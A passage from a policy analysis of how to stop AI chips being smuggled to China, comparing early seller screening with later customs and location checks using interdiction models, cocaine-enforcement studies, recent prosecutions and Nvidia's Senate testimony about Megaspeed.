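The second approach is to strengthen customs services in the countries the goods pass through. Harithas makes the most detailed case for this, although he mainly argues for acting upstream. He thinks seven of the eleven smuggling tactics he lists are more likely in developing countries, where ports often lack good scanners and trained staff. He also worries about relying on BIS alone, since it may not recognise tactics specific to one hub.

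Harithas proposes regional units, each with two to four American specialists and officers on loan from partner countries' customs services. A customs officer who noticed a suspicious shipment could ask the unit for advice at once, and the unit would send intelligence to the ports. He models the units partly on a specialist Dutch customs team that can demand information from traders, enter their premises and run criminal investigations. Partner countries would also get software that would score each shipment for risk, flag odd routes, compare documents and pool data between ports.

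Few customs officers have any practice with export control cases. Harithas reports that even Germany, a huge exporter, handles only a double-digit number of criminal proceedings a year. A regional unit could build experience that no single port would get. Its American staff would cost little, but officers on loan would need security clearances, and ports would have to share data they now keep to themselves.

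Partner governments may not want help enforcing export controls. Customs services exist mainly to collect duties on imports and keep trade moving, and a port can lose business if exports slow down. Harithas therefore prefers training and equipment to sanctions. That seems right, but training and equipment do not give a port a reason to hold up a profitable shipment to enforce another country's law.

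The third approach is to keep verifying hardware after delivery. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act, want exporters to use location verification, which means technical methods of providing evidence of where a chip or server is. In a March 2026 letter released by Cotton's office (2026), they cited the Supermicro charges and several other smuggling cases. They conceded that "no tool is foolproof", but argued that these methods would let American companies sell abroad with more confidence and open new markets.

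The sponsors think checks after delivery could partly replace restrictions on who may buy. An official who can find out next month whether a server is still in Malaysia can be less suspicious today. CSIS objects that officials can learn little from a chip's location about who is using it, since a machine in Singapore could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. That is true, but it matters more for remote access than for smuggling, because a server that has been physically moved to China is in the wrong place whoever uses it.

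### Combining the stages

Most analysts favor a combination of measures. CNAS recommends stronger due diligence, location verification, more intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, and argues that these measures would work better together. It also proposes that anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled servers or similar items abroad notify BIS within a month.

Suppose 300 servers stop reporting from a data centre in Johor. Their serial numbers alone would lead BIS to the first sale. With notifications of each later sale, it could trace the servers to their last known owner, find out what else that owner had ordered, and warn other sellers. Sale records thus make later checks more useful, and those checks show which buyers to refuse. Tang and Tran report that the experts they convened held a similar view, seeing location signals as a way to decide which cases to investigate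 first, not as proof against diversion.

Extra layers of enforcement add less protection when the same trick defeats several of them. Three independent checks that each caught 30% of diversions would together catch about 66% (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). But a real cloud company with a building and some customers may satisfy the seller, the licensing officer and the first inspector for the same reasons, and the combined rate could then be close to 30%. A second layer is therefore more useful if it checks something the first cannot, such as whether the machines are still there a year later.

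Supporters of layered enforcement still have to choose what to fund first. In 2025 CNAS found that one American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would strengthen one layer by stationing more officers abroad, but Congress could spend the same money on auditing resellers or hiring analysts. Peters describes BIS's resources as "spread thin". Visits, investigations and joint work with foreign customs all compete for his budget, so supporters of layering need a way to choose among them. Due diligence and location verification do not, because sellers pay for the first and chip designers would pay for most of the work on the second.

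That choice depends partly on whether an early check stops more diversion than a late one of equal quality. Harithas thinks it does, because hardware is harder to trace after it departs. His critics can reply that some diversion has not begun by then, and that one late discovery may prevent several later shipments by the same smuggler. In practice, the checks differ in quality. A sales manager, a customs officer in Singapore and an inspector in a Malaysian data centre each see different evidence, and how often it reveals diversion is an empirical question. They also have different powers. The manager can refuse an order in an afternoon, while an American official who learns that servers are in a foreign warehouse may need another government's help to inspect them.

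## When an earlier check stops more diversion

Harithas thinks an early check stops more diversion than an equally good late one. He relies on his ratings of eleven tactics and on a claim that the chance of evasion compounds along a route. Both grounds are weaker than they look, but a different argument leads to a similar conclusion under certain conditions.

If a "low" rating counts as 1, "medium" as 2, "medium–high" as 2.5 and "high" as 3, the two procurement tactics average 2.75. The average drops to 2.4 for the five customs tactics, rises to about 2.8 for the three port-exit tactics, and reaches 3 for transshipment, where Harithas rates only one tactic. Without human carriers, the customs tactics would also average 2.75.

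Averages are probably the wrong measure, since a smuggler picks the tactic he expects to work. Every stage has at least one tactic that Harithas rates "high", so the stages are equally easy to get through when compared by their highest-rated tactic. The ratings are also one author's judgement. If a second analyst raised front companies from "medium–high" to "high", procurement would have the same average as transshipment.

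### Does evasion compound?

Harithas writes that, other things being equal, the risk of evasion "surges almost exponentially" as a smuggling operation gets longer and more complex. If check *i* stops a shipment with probability *p*ᵢ, and passing one check has no bearing on the chance of passing the next, the chance of passing all of them is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

No term in this product is greater than 1, so an extra check can only lower the smuggler's chances. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller detects 30% of diversions and three later checks detect 5% each. The smuggler gets through with probability 0.7 × 0.95³, or about 60%, compared with 70% if the seller were the only check. One of Harithas's hypothetical shipments passes through eight countries and crosses seven borders. If each border check detected 5% of diversions, those checks alone would stop about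 30% of such shipments.

An early check has no advantage in this formula either, because the order of the terms makes no difference. A check that catches 30% of the attempts reaching it reduces total diversion by the same amount whether it comes first or last. The same improvement does, however, reduce diversion more when the check is already strong. In the example, raising the seller's detection rate by ten points cuts the smuggler's chance of success from 60% to 51%, while raising one of the 5% checks by ten points cuts it only to 54%. But a weak check may be much cheaper to improve.

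Harithas may have been thinking of the number of possible routes, which does grow exponentially. With five possible hubs at each of three stops, there are 125 routes, and an investigator who has lost track of a shipment may have to consider all of them. That is a good reason to expect tracing to get harder after departure, but more possible routes do not make a shipment more likely to pass the checks on the route it takes.

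A longer route can also help a smuggler if it weakens the checks that follow. Suppose customs officers stop 30% of diverted servers sent directly from one country to China, but only 10% of those that arrive from a second country with fresh paperwork. If the check on the way into the second country stops 5%, the detour raises the chance that a server reaches China from 70% to about 86% (0.95 × 0.9). These figures are invented too, but drug traffickers do seem to make such detours.

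In *Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects*, Peters, Oetker and colleagues (2026) modelled cocaine moving among 224 countries joined by land borders or container shipping. They used the same product formula for routes with several legs. They gave every link a risk based on factors such as container traffic, corruption and distance from the producing countries, and assumed that traffickers choose the routes with the least total risk. The model matched known seizures much better than a version in which traffickers used as few links as possible. Some of that advantage comes from choosing the settings that best fitted the seizure data, since the simpler version had no such settings to adjust. Still, the result is evidence that traffickers will cross an extra border to avoid a risky one.

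### Checks that smugglers can avoid

Route choice supports Harithas's conclusion better than compounding does. Suppose every seller detects 30% of false buyers, and a smuggler can then ship through any of three hubs, which detect 20%, 10% and 2% of diverted shipments. The smuggler will use the third hub, and 68.6% of attempts will succeed (0.7 × 0.98). The table shows how various improvements would change that success rate. All the figures are illustrative.

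| Change | Detection at the seller he uses | Detection at the hub he uses | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 68.6% |
| Strictest hub goes from 20% to 50% | 30% | 2% | 68.6% |
| Weakest hub goes from 2% to 25% | 30% | 10% | 63.0% |
| All three hubs go to 30% | 30% | 30% | 49.0% |
| All sellers go to 50% | 50% | 2% | 49.0% |
| All sellers go to 50% except one at 5% | 5% | 2% | 93.1% |

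Adding any number of inspectors at the strictest hub would not stop any more shipments. Improving checks at the weakest hub helps only until another hub becomes the weakest. Raising the sellers' detection rate from 30% to 50% stops as much diversion as bringing all three hubs up to 30%, because every route starts with a sale.

The last row of the table shows that a single careless seller can make upstream enforcement fail, leaving the smuggler better off than he was before anyone tightened checks. An upstream programme that reaches Nvidia's main partners but misses small resellers could therefore stop very little diversion, at least by buyers whose orders a small reseller can fill.

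These examples assume that smugglers know which sellers and hubs are careless. Most models of the problem share that assumption, according to *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009), which studies evaders who do not react to where the checks are. If smugglers in the example divided their shipments evenly among the three hubs, raising the strictest hub to 50% would cut their success rate from about 63% to 56%. But the benefit would shrink as smugglers learned from seizures. Customs services could preserve some of it by moving inspections around without notice.

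Transport costs can also limit a smuggler's choice of route. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) allows for this by giving routes different costs as well as different risks. The cost of another flight hardly matters for AI servers, though, because each server is worth so much.

### Where every route must pass

Operations researchers call the general problem network interdiction. They represent places as points joined by links, each with a capacity, which is the most it can carry. The maximum flow is the most that can travel from the starting point to the destination. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route between the two. By a basic theorem, the maximum flow equals the total capacity of the minimum cut, which is the cut with the lowest total capacity.

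In *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), Wood considered an enemy who tries to send as much as possible through a network, and an interdictor who has the resources to block only some of the links and tries to minimize the maximum flow that remains. In an invented chip example, suppose three careless resellers could supply smugglers with 100, 60 and 40 servers a month, and two hubs could each handle 500. The resellers form the minimum cut, with a capacity of 200 servers a month. Closing the largest reseller halves the flow, while closing a hub changes nothing because the other can carry everything.

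Capacity also limits how many servers smugglers can get through a careless seller. The reseller with 40 servers a month can supply no more than that to smugglers avoiding stricter sellers. A scheme as large as the one prosecutors allege at Supermicro would need a much bigger supplier, and there are few of those to watch.

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) models a smuggler who chooses a route and an inspector who chooses one link to watch, each without knowing the other's plan. Both choose partly at random so that the other cannot exploit a pattern. If detection is equally likely on every link the inspector might watch, the inspector's chance of catching the smuggler is that probability divided by the number of links in the smallest cut, the smallest set of links that together block every route. Suppose an inspection team finds diverted servers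 half the time when they pass the point it is watching. If every shipment must pass a single point, the team catches 50%. If shipments can go through any of three hubs and the team can watch only one at a time, it catches about 17%, and with ten freight forwarders it catches 5%.

A government can also put one complete barrier behind another. Baïou and Barahona (2016), in *Network Disconnection Games*, count how many separate barriers a set of checkpoints forms, where a barrier counts only if it covers every route. They reason that someone who may slip past one checkpoint is more likely to be caught where there are several barriers. The maximum number of separate barriers in a network equals the number of links on its shortest route. Checks at three alternative hubs therefore form only one barrier together, and none if smugglers can fly the goods directly to China. A smuggler who takes a roundabout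 route will meet extra checks, but officials cannot rely on those checks because he can choose a shorter route next time.

All this assumes that officials know the network. Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, studied how to block trafficking routes when the network is uncertain. They used 156 places on cocaine routes through Central America to generate many possible networks that fitted the limited regional data. Blocking a modest number of places reduced the flow significantly, but the best places to block varied substantially between networks. They then looked for choices that would keep the flow low even in the worst case, and found a core set of places that were useful at every budget. Their model treats a blocked place as completely closed, so it overstates what a real checkpoint can do.

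Another argument for acting upstream is that chip smuggling routes are poorly known. Officials know that a diverted Nvidia chip was first sold by Nvidia, even if they do not know which Asian freight forwarders handled it later. To act downstream, they have to guess which hubs matter, and smugglers may move to other hubs once officials act.

Peters and colleagues simulated such a change by raising the inspection risk for ships from Panama to seven European countries. In the model, the most likely undetected routes shifted to others, including Brazil to Belgium and Ecuador to France. When they extended the inspections to ships from the rest of Latin America and the Caribbean, new routes appeared from Morocco to Spain and from Russia to Poland. Some shift was inevitable because the model's traffickers always look for the lowest risk. The simulation is better evidence of where traffic might go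 than of how much would move.

Sellers' checks do not stop all diversion either. A buyer may pass the check honestly and only later decide to resell his servers. The number of sellers also depends on the product. Harithas found only 18 authorised firms selling Nvidia's chips in Japan, but smugglers also want gaming cards, which ordinary computer shops stock. An indictment of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, alleges that servers sent to China contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. The argument for controlling the first sale is much stronger for an eight-chip server than for a card that anyone can buy in a shop.

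### When the smuggler tries again

A buyer refused by one seller can try another. Suppose each seller independently refuses 80% of false buyers. A smuggler who tries three sellers then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding at least one who will supply him, and with ten sellers his chance rises to 89%. A refusal rate that looks excellent in one company's audit may therefore do little to stop diversion across the market.

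The calculation exaggerates how much trying again helps if sellers tend to refuse the same people. If 80% of false buyers had papers so bad that no seller would accept them, trying again would not help, and the success rate would stay at 20%. In practice, sellers' refusals probably overlap only partly, because sellers look for similar warning signs but differ in how carefully they look and how badly they want the sale.

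When sellers share refusals, a smuggler gains less by trying again. If a warning from the first seller led the second and third to refuse 95% of the time, the smuggler's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would fall from 49% to 28%. The warning would have to cover directors, addresses and sources of payment, which are harder to change than a company's name.

Repeated shipments can also make a smuggler easier to stop, if one detection ends his whole operation. Suppose he sends one shipment a month, and officials shut him down the first time they catch one. A check that catches 10% of shipments will let through nine, on average, before it catches one. An investigation that is certain to succeed but takes 18 months will let through 18. In this example, the check lets fewer shipments through than the investigation as long as it catches more than about 5% of them.

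Known cases of chip diversion have often taken a long time to detect. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes two. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. In October 2026, officers arrested the owner of Earthmade over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In both cases, investigators reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later.

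How soon diversion is detected matters more than where in the supply chain it is detected. A customs officer in Singapore who finds a shipment three weeks after the sale prevents nearly as many later shipments as a seller who spots the first order. A seller who refuses an order but tells no one does not stop the buyer from trying again elsewhere. Early checks therefore prevent repeated diversion only when sellers report their suspicions and somebody follows them up.

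### Why early enforcement did badly against cocaine

Drug policy gives a reason for caution about acting close to the source. *Controlling Cocaine* (Rydell and Everingham, 1994), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared three ways of attacking the supply of cocaine to the United States with treatment for heavy users. For each, it estimated how much extra the government would have to spend in the first year to reduce consumption over 15 years by a total equal to 1% of one year's consumption, with later reductions discounted at 4% a year.

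They estimated that source-country control, which meant destroying coca crops and seizing cocaine in countries such as Peru, Bolivia and Colombia, would cost $783 million. Interdiction on the way to the United States would cost $366 million, and enforcement inside the country $246 million. Enforcement was cheaper at each later stage, but treatment was cheaper still, at $34 million.

In Rydell and Everingham's model, enforcement works mainly by making cocaine more expensive. Suppliers replace what they lose, pay workers more for the risk of prison, spend money to avoid the police, and pass these costs on to customers. They assumed that a 1% rise in price would eventually reduce consumption by 0.5%. An extra $246 million spent on domestic enforcement would add about $750 million to suppliers' costs, or 2% of what users spent on cocaine, and so cut consumption by 1%.

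Seizing drugs near the source adds little to their final price because they are cheap to replace there. A kilogram cost about $4,400 in the source country, $17,000 in transit and $129,200 on American streets. If officials seized 20% at the source, suppliers would need another quarter of a kilogram for each kilogram that got through. That would cost them $1,100, less than 1% of the street price. The same seizure rate in transit would cost them about $4,250.

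Rydell and Everingham warn that replacement cost is not the only factor, since seizures also cost the government different amounts at different stages. Seizures of cocaine accounted for only 43% of the effect of all three kinds of enforcement, and about a third came from what suppliers spent to avoid losses and arrests. An early check on chip buyers could similarly raise costs even for smugglers who passed it, by making them rent offices, invent business records and pay people to act as directors.

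The study's ranking is very uncertain. A committee of the National Academies concluded in 1999 that the study was useful for thinking about the cocaine market but provided no usable findings on which policy was most cost-effective. Plausible changes to its assumptions could reverse its main conclusions. The committee also reviewed a 1997 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had estimated that intercepting cocaine near its source would achieve the same 1% reduction for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The committee found that study no more reliable as a guide to cost-effectiveness.

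In *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, RAND researchers Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000) rejected most of the criticism but accepted that costs might pass down the supply chain differently from the way the model assumed. The model adds up costs stage by stage, so an extra dollar at the source adds roughly a dollar to the street price. If each dealer instead marked up his purchase price by a fixed percentage, that dollar would become about $29 on the street. Dividing the $783 million figure for source-country control by 29 gives $27 million, which would make it the cheapest kind of enforcement. This arithmetic is rough, but it shows how much the ranking of early and late enforcement depends on one uncertain assumption.

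### Do the cocaine results apply to chips?

Chips are already expensive when smugglers first buy them. Cocaine at the source costs about 3% of its street price, while the $40,000 retail price of an H100 is about 80% of the smuggled price in the order CNAS describes. Seizing 20% of smuggled chips soon after the sale would therefore add $10,000 to the cost of each one that got through. Source-country drug control has performed poorly mainly because the lost product is cheap to replace, which is not true of seized chips. The dispute over how costs pass down the chain also matters less for chips, because their total markup is much smaller.

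A refusal costs the smuggler far less than a seizure. Suppose he has $10 million and buys servers in loads worth $2.5 million. Four seizures in a row would take all his money, while after four refusals he would have lost only some time and perhaps a front company. In that respect, a refused order is even cheaper to replace than coca leaf. Officials who spot a suspicious sale early could still make him lose the goods by letting the sale go ahead and seizing them before export, but they would risk losing track of the goods.

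Another difference favours upstream enforcement. Rydell and Everingham assumed that anyone could enter the cocaine business at any level, so new suppliers would replace those who dropped out. This is true of front companies, but it is much harder to start making advanced chips. If Nvidia and every firm that resells its servers refused to supply a smuggler, he would have to persuade a legitimate owner to sell, steal the hardware or use weaker chips.

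As a rough rule, the share of all diversion that a check stops for good is

*a* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

where *a* is the share of diverted hardware that passes the check after the plan to divert it exists, *d* is the share of that hardware the check catches, and *r* is the share of those catches that smugglers make up for with another attempt. Suppose 80% of diversion passes a seller's check with the plan already in place, sellers catch 30% of it, and smugglers replace half of what they lose. The check stops 12% of all diversion. A hub that handles 25% of diverted goods, catches 40% of them and sees smugglers replace only a fifth would stop 8%. These numbers are invented, and a fair comparison would also divide each result by what the check costs the government.

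With these figures, sellers stop more diversion than the hub if they catch over 20% of false buyers. If they catch only 10%, they stop 4% of diversion, half as much as the hub. Sharing refusals would help sellers by lowering *r*. If smugglers replaced a quarter of their losses instead of half, sellers who caught 30% of false buyers would stop 18% of diversion. Early enforcement therefore works best when smugglers plan the diversion before the sale, cannot find a careless seller with enough stock, and gain little by trying again. Even then, sellers must tell false buyers from real ones often enough to make up for the seizures that a later check would bring.

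## Whether sellers can recognise a false buyer

How well upstream enforcement works depends largely on how often sellers recognise a false buyer, which nobody has measured. Two recent prosecutions and the Senate's questioning of Nvidia in December 2026 give some idea of what sellers notice and how they respond.

### What a seller can check

Before releasing the goods, a seller can ask who owns the buyer, what business it has done, where it will run the servers, who is paying and where the goods will go, but a well-prepared front company has an answer to each question.

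| What the seller checks | What should worry the seller | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A Chinese parent, or owners nobody can trace | The registered owner may be acting for someone else |
| Business history | Too few customers, staff or earlier projects for an order of this size | The buyer may invent them, or run a real business as cover |
| Data-centre capacity | No site with enough power and cooling | The buyer may rent a real site for a short time |
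| Payment | Money from China or from an unrelated company | The seller sees only the last transfer |
| Delivery address | A warehouse, a forwarder or a private home | The servers may reach the declared site and then leave |

Ownership matters most in law, because a seller needs a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent wherever that company operates. Company registries often name the directors and direct shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, registered in a country that publishes less, the seller may not be able to find out who owns it.

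A short business history is a common but weak warning sign. According to CNAS, a smuggler can typically set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing it can take years. Honest buyers are often new too. Jensen Huang told senators that almost all the executives at a dinner Nvidia held for new cloud customers in Southeast Asia in late 2023 worked for young companies, according to a transcript in the newsletter Decoding Fox News (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

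Data-centre capacity is harder to fake. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 500 such servers need about 5 megawatts, plus cooling. Few buildings can supply that much power, and a seller can ask for the lease and telephone the operator. The Malaysian front company that bought 2,400 H100s would have passed a simple version of this check, since its broker had rented data-centre space. But if a buyer rents space for only a few months to house machines that should run for years, the seller has reason to ask why, and so may learn more from the length of the lease than from the address.

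A sign is useful if false buyers show it much more often than honest ones. Suppose 2% of buyers are false, and 80% of false buyers were founded less than two years ago, but so were 40% of honest ones. Learning that a buyer is new raises the chance that it is false from 2% to only about 4%. If half of false buyers but only 2% of honest ones cannot name a site with enough power, that sign alone raises the chance from 2% to about 34%. These percentages are invented, but a seller with good records of past customers could estimate real ones.

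Analysts expected smugglers to use front companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Erich Grunewald works, modelled purchases through them in 2023. That October, Grunewald and Tim Fist, who together wrote the CNAS report, gave a concerted smuggling effort an even chance of getting more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was about 140,000. Because both numbers are estimates for the same year, the difference shows how much they revised their view, not how much smuggling grew. The single Malaysian order would have been almost a fifth of the earlier figure, which suggests that front companies could place much larger orders than Grunewald and Fist had expected.

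### Why most alarms are false

When few buyers are false, even a fairly good screen flags more honest orders than false ones. Suppose a seller receives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are false, and its screen catches half of the false orders and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 10 false orders and 49 honest ones (5% of 980), so about one flagged order in six is false. The other 10 false orders go through, along with 931 honest ones.

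A seller who refused all 59 flagged orders would turn away about five honest customers for every false buyer. It would do better to investigate the flagged orders first. Suppose it visits each flagged buyer's site, and the visits expose 80% of the false buyers among them but also lead it to reject 10% of the honest ones. It would then refuse 8 false orders and about 5 honest ones, after 59 visits instead of the 1,000 needed to visit every buyer. But it would catch 40% of all false buyers, because it would not visit the 10 who passed the first screen.

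The seller could make the first screen stricter. If the stricter screen caught 75% of false orders and flagged 15% of honest ones, it would flag 15 false orders and 147 honest ones. The seller would catch five more false orders but have to investigate 98 more honest ones.

The original screen works much better on a riskier group of buyers. If 100 of the 1,000 orders were false, it would flag 50 false orders and 45 honest ones. This is a reason to concentrate on buyers such as first-time customers ordering hundreds of servers for a known transshipment hub.

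Nobody knows what share of actual orders comes from false buyers, but Grunewald and Fist suggest that regional sales offer a hint. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although all of Southeast Asia had only 300 new AI companies between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany. They infer that a reasonable share of the chips was going to China. The evidence is weak, because customers can be invoiced in Singapore but receive the goods elsewhere, and because foreign cloud companies build data centres in the region. It is a better reason to check Southeast Asian orders more closely than to assume any particular share of false orders when screening.

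### Two prosecutions

In November 2025, federal agents arrested four people over exports of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the alleged buyer was Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that two of the defendants owned. Despite its name, it had never taken part in a property deal.

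An estate agency that orders AI chips should worry any seller, but prosecutors allege that the seller in this case took part in the scheme. Brian Raymond, one of the four defendants, allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. If the allegation is true, better screening at his company would have made no difference. His suppliers might have discovered the problem by asking who his customers were and checking the answer. Otherwise they would probably have seen only an American electronics firm buying stock.

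The group allegedly exported 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A supplier further up the chain could not see those transfers, though a bank or investigator could.

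The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a case from March 2026 in which sellers behaved quite differently. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

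That month, with a compliance review approaching, English asked the hardware company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was among the recipients. It added that American companies could not sell to businesses headquartered in China. In early February, the chipmaker did its own review and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale never went through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers from the same hardware company for a second Thai firm, and that deal failed too.

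The sellers' suspicions probably stopped the first sale, but this has not been established. The Justice Department gives the order of events without stating who ended the deal or why. The hardware company had doubts in January, but the chip maker's failed check came later and may have mattered more. The buyers had also paid only about 12% of the price and may have been unable to raise the rest.

The certificates did not expose the buyers, since English signed one for each order. Requests for company information did not help much either. In a 2023 message, Kelly wrote that the seller wanted details of the company, its customers and its revenue, and English allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks before. Suspicion arose from the list of people on an email and from the chip maker's own attempt to confirm the end user. Both depended on staff comparing the buyer's story with information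 the buyer had not prepared for them.

The size of the orders probably also helped. CNAS notes that large orders often involve a negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, which gives two companies a chance to review them. If each controlled server held eight chips, English's two orders covered 8,800 chips, 22 times as many as the Tampa group allegedly got to China. A smuggler can avoid a second review by buying in smaller lots, but needs more sellers and more time to do so.

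English tried again three months later, despite the doubts and a failed sale. Officers made the first arrest in March 2026, more than two years after the "odd" email. We also cannot tell from two cases how often sellers spot false buyers. A seller who quietly turns down a suspicious customer may never appear in a court document, and one who sells to a smuggler nobody catches will not appear either.

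### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is harder for a seller to judge than a shell company because it ran real data centres. Its reported imports exceeded Nvidia's count of its chips by about 50,000. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that uses public records to trace illicit networks, cites Bloomberg and The New York Times in describing Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found a network of ultimate beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company, who "may have ties" to China.

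That finding is a good reason to ask more questions before shipping billions of dollars of hardware, but it does not prove that Nvidia needed a licence to supply Megaspeed. The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and an owner with Chinese ties may live and do business in Singapore.

Huang told senators that, as far as he recalled, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, and that Nvidia had stopped supplying it for other reasons. At the same hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen described it as an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can change owners. A seller who checks only the current owner would miss the Chinese connection, but asking where the company came from would at least reveal a reason to investigate. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, October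 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, after visiting its data centres. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Huang testified that this led Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, to stop the shipments. Refusing an inspection is a much stronger sign of a false buyer than being a new customer, and boxed servers are the easiest to send elsewhere. But Nvidia learned of the refusal only after it had supplied the hardware, when it could protect only later shipments.

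Nvidia may have had cause to stop sooner. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Straits Times reports that he testified he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting them. The two accounts are compatible if Huang knew of the investigation in 2024 but did not take the suspicion seriously until 2025. In that case, Nvidia remained willing to sell to Megaspeed for at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation.

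Huang's denial that Megaspeed diverted chips changed slightly between his House and Senate statements. On 1 December, he told House members in writing that it had not done so "to the best of my knowledge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent media reports had raised more questions (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). When senators pressed him, he repeated that he believed it had not (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

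His main evidence was that Nvidia had compared the inventory in Megaspeed's data centres with what it had shipped and found nothing to support the claims. However, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, he told Van Hollen that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the media and did not yet know all of them. In late November, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, had reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. A count at Megaspeed's own sites cannot rule out diversion through companies that Nvidia had not identified.

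Jensen Huang also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang that began in late 2024, when Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed. He testified that Nvidia's business team managed the account throughout. The relationship matters because a chief executive can usually overrule the staff who screen customers. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The committee may be the most useful change, since a board can overrule a chief executive.

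### Smuggling further down the chain

At the Senate hearing, Huang publicly conceded for the first time that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. On this account, diversion happens after other companies have sold the hardware, and Nvidia often cannot know who ends up with it.

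There is good evidence that long supply chains prevent authorised sellers from screening some buyers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through uncredentialed companies, so no authorised seller had a chance to screen the universities. But the length of the supply chain cannot explain why Nvidia did not know who Megaspeed's owners and affiliates were, because Nvidia knew Megaspeed by name, visited its data centres and counted its chips.

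On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime. He added that Nvidia had helped the department investigate other companies, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). The statement is some evidence in their favour, but it did not result from a full inquiry. Three people told Reuters that the department had conducted no formal investigation of Huang before President Trump called him exonerated, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Blanche left room for charges if evidence emerged later.

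A company can also do too little to check its customers without committing a crime. Much depends on what officials told Nvidia, and when. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this. A specific written warning about Megaspeed would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it lacked "knowledge", which BIS defines broadly.

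### Sellers who profit from the sale

Sellers profit from false orders as well as honest ones. Suppose a reseller would make $500,000 on a $10 million order that its screen has flagged, and that 17% of flagged orders are false, as in the example above. The maximum civil penalty would be $20 million. On average, accepting the order would earn the reseller more than refusing it unless false sales brought the full penalty more than about 15% of the time. This calculation leaves out prison and the loss of future supplies, which would deter many sellers. But BIS's reported reluctance to fine unknowing sellers makes the full penalty less likely.

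In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS change this by charging companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags. Ignoring a red flag would then be riskier for a reseller than investigating it.

Nvidia has more room to be strict than a reseller does. Grunewald and Fist argue that it could redirect chips from risky buyers in Asia to American customers, because American demand was strong. Huang's testimony suggests that Nvidia disagrees. When Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed while American companies wanted the same chips, Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. A company that wants a share of every market has a reason to keep a doubtful foreign customer even when it could sell the chips at home.

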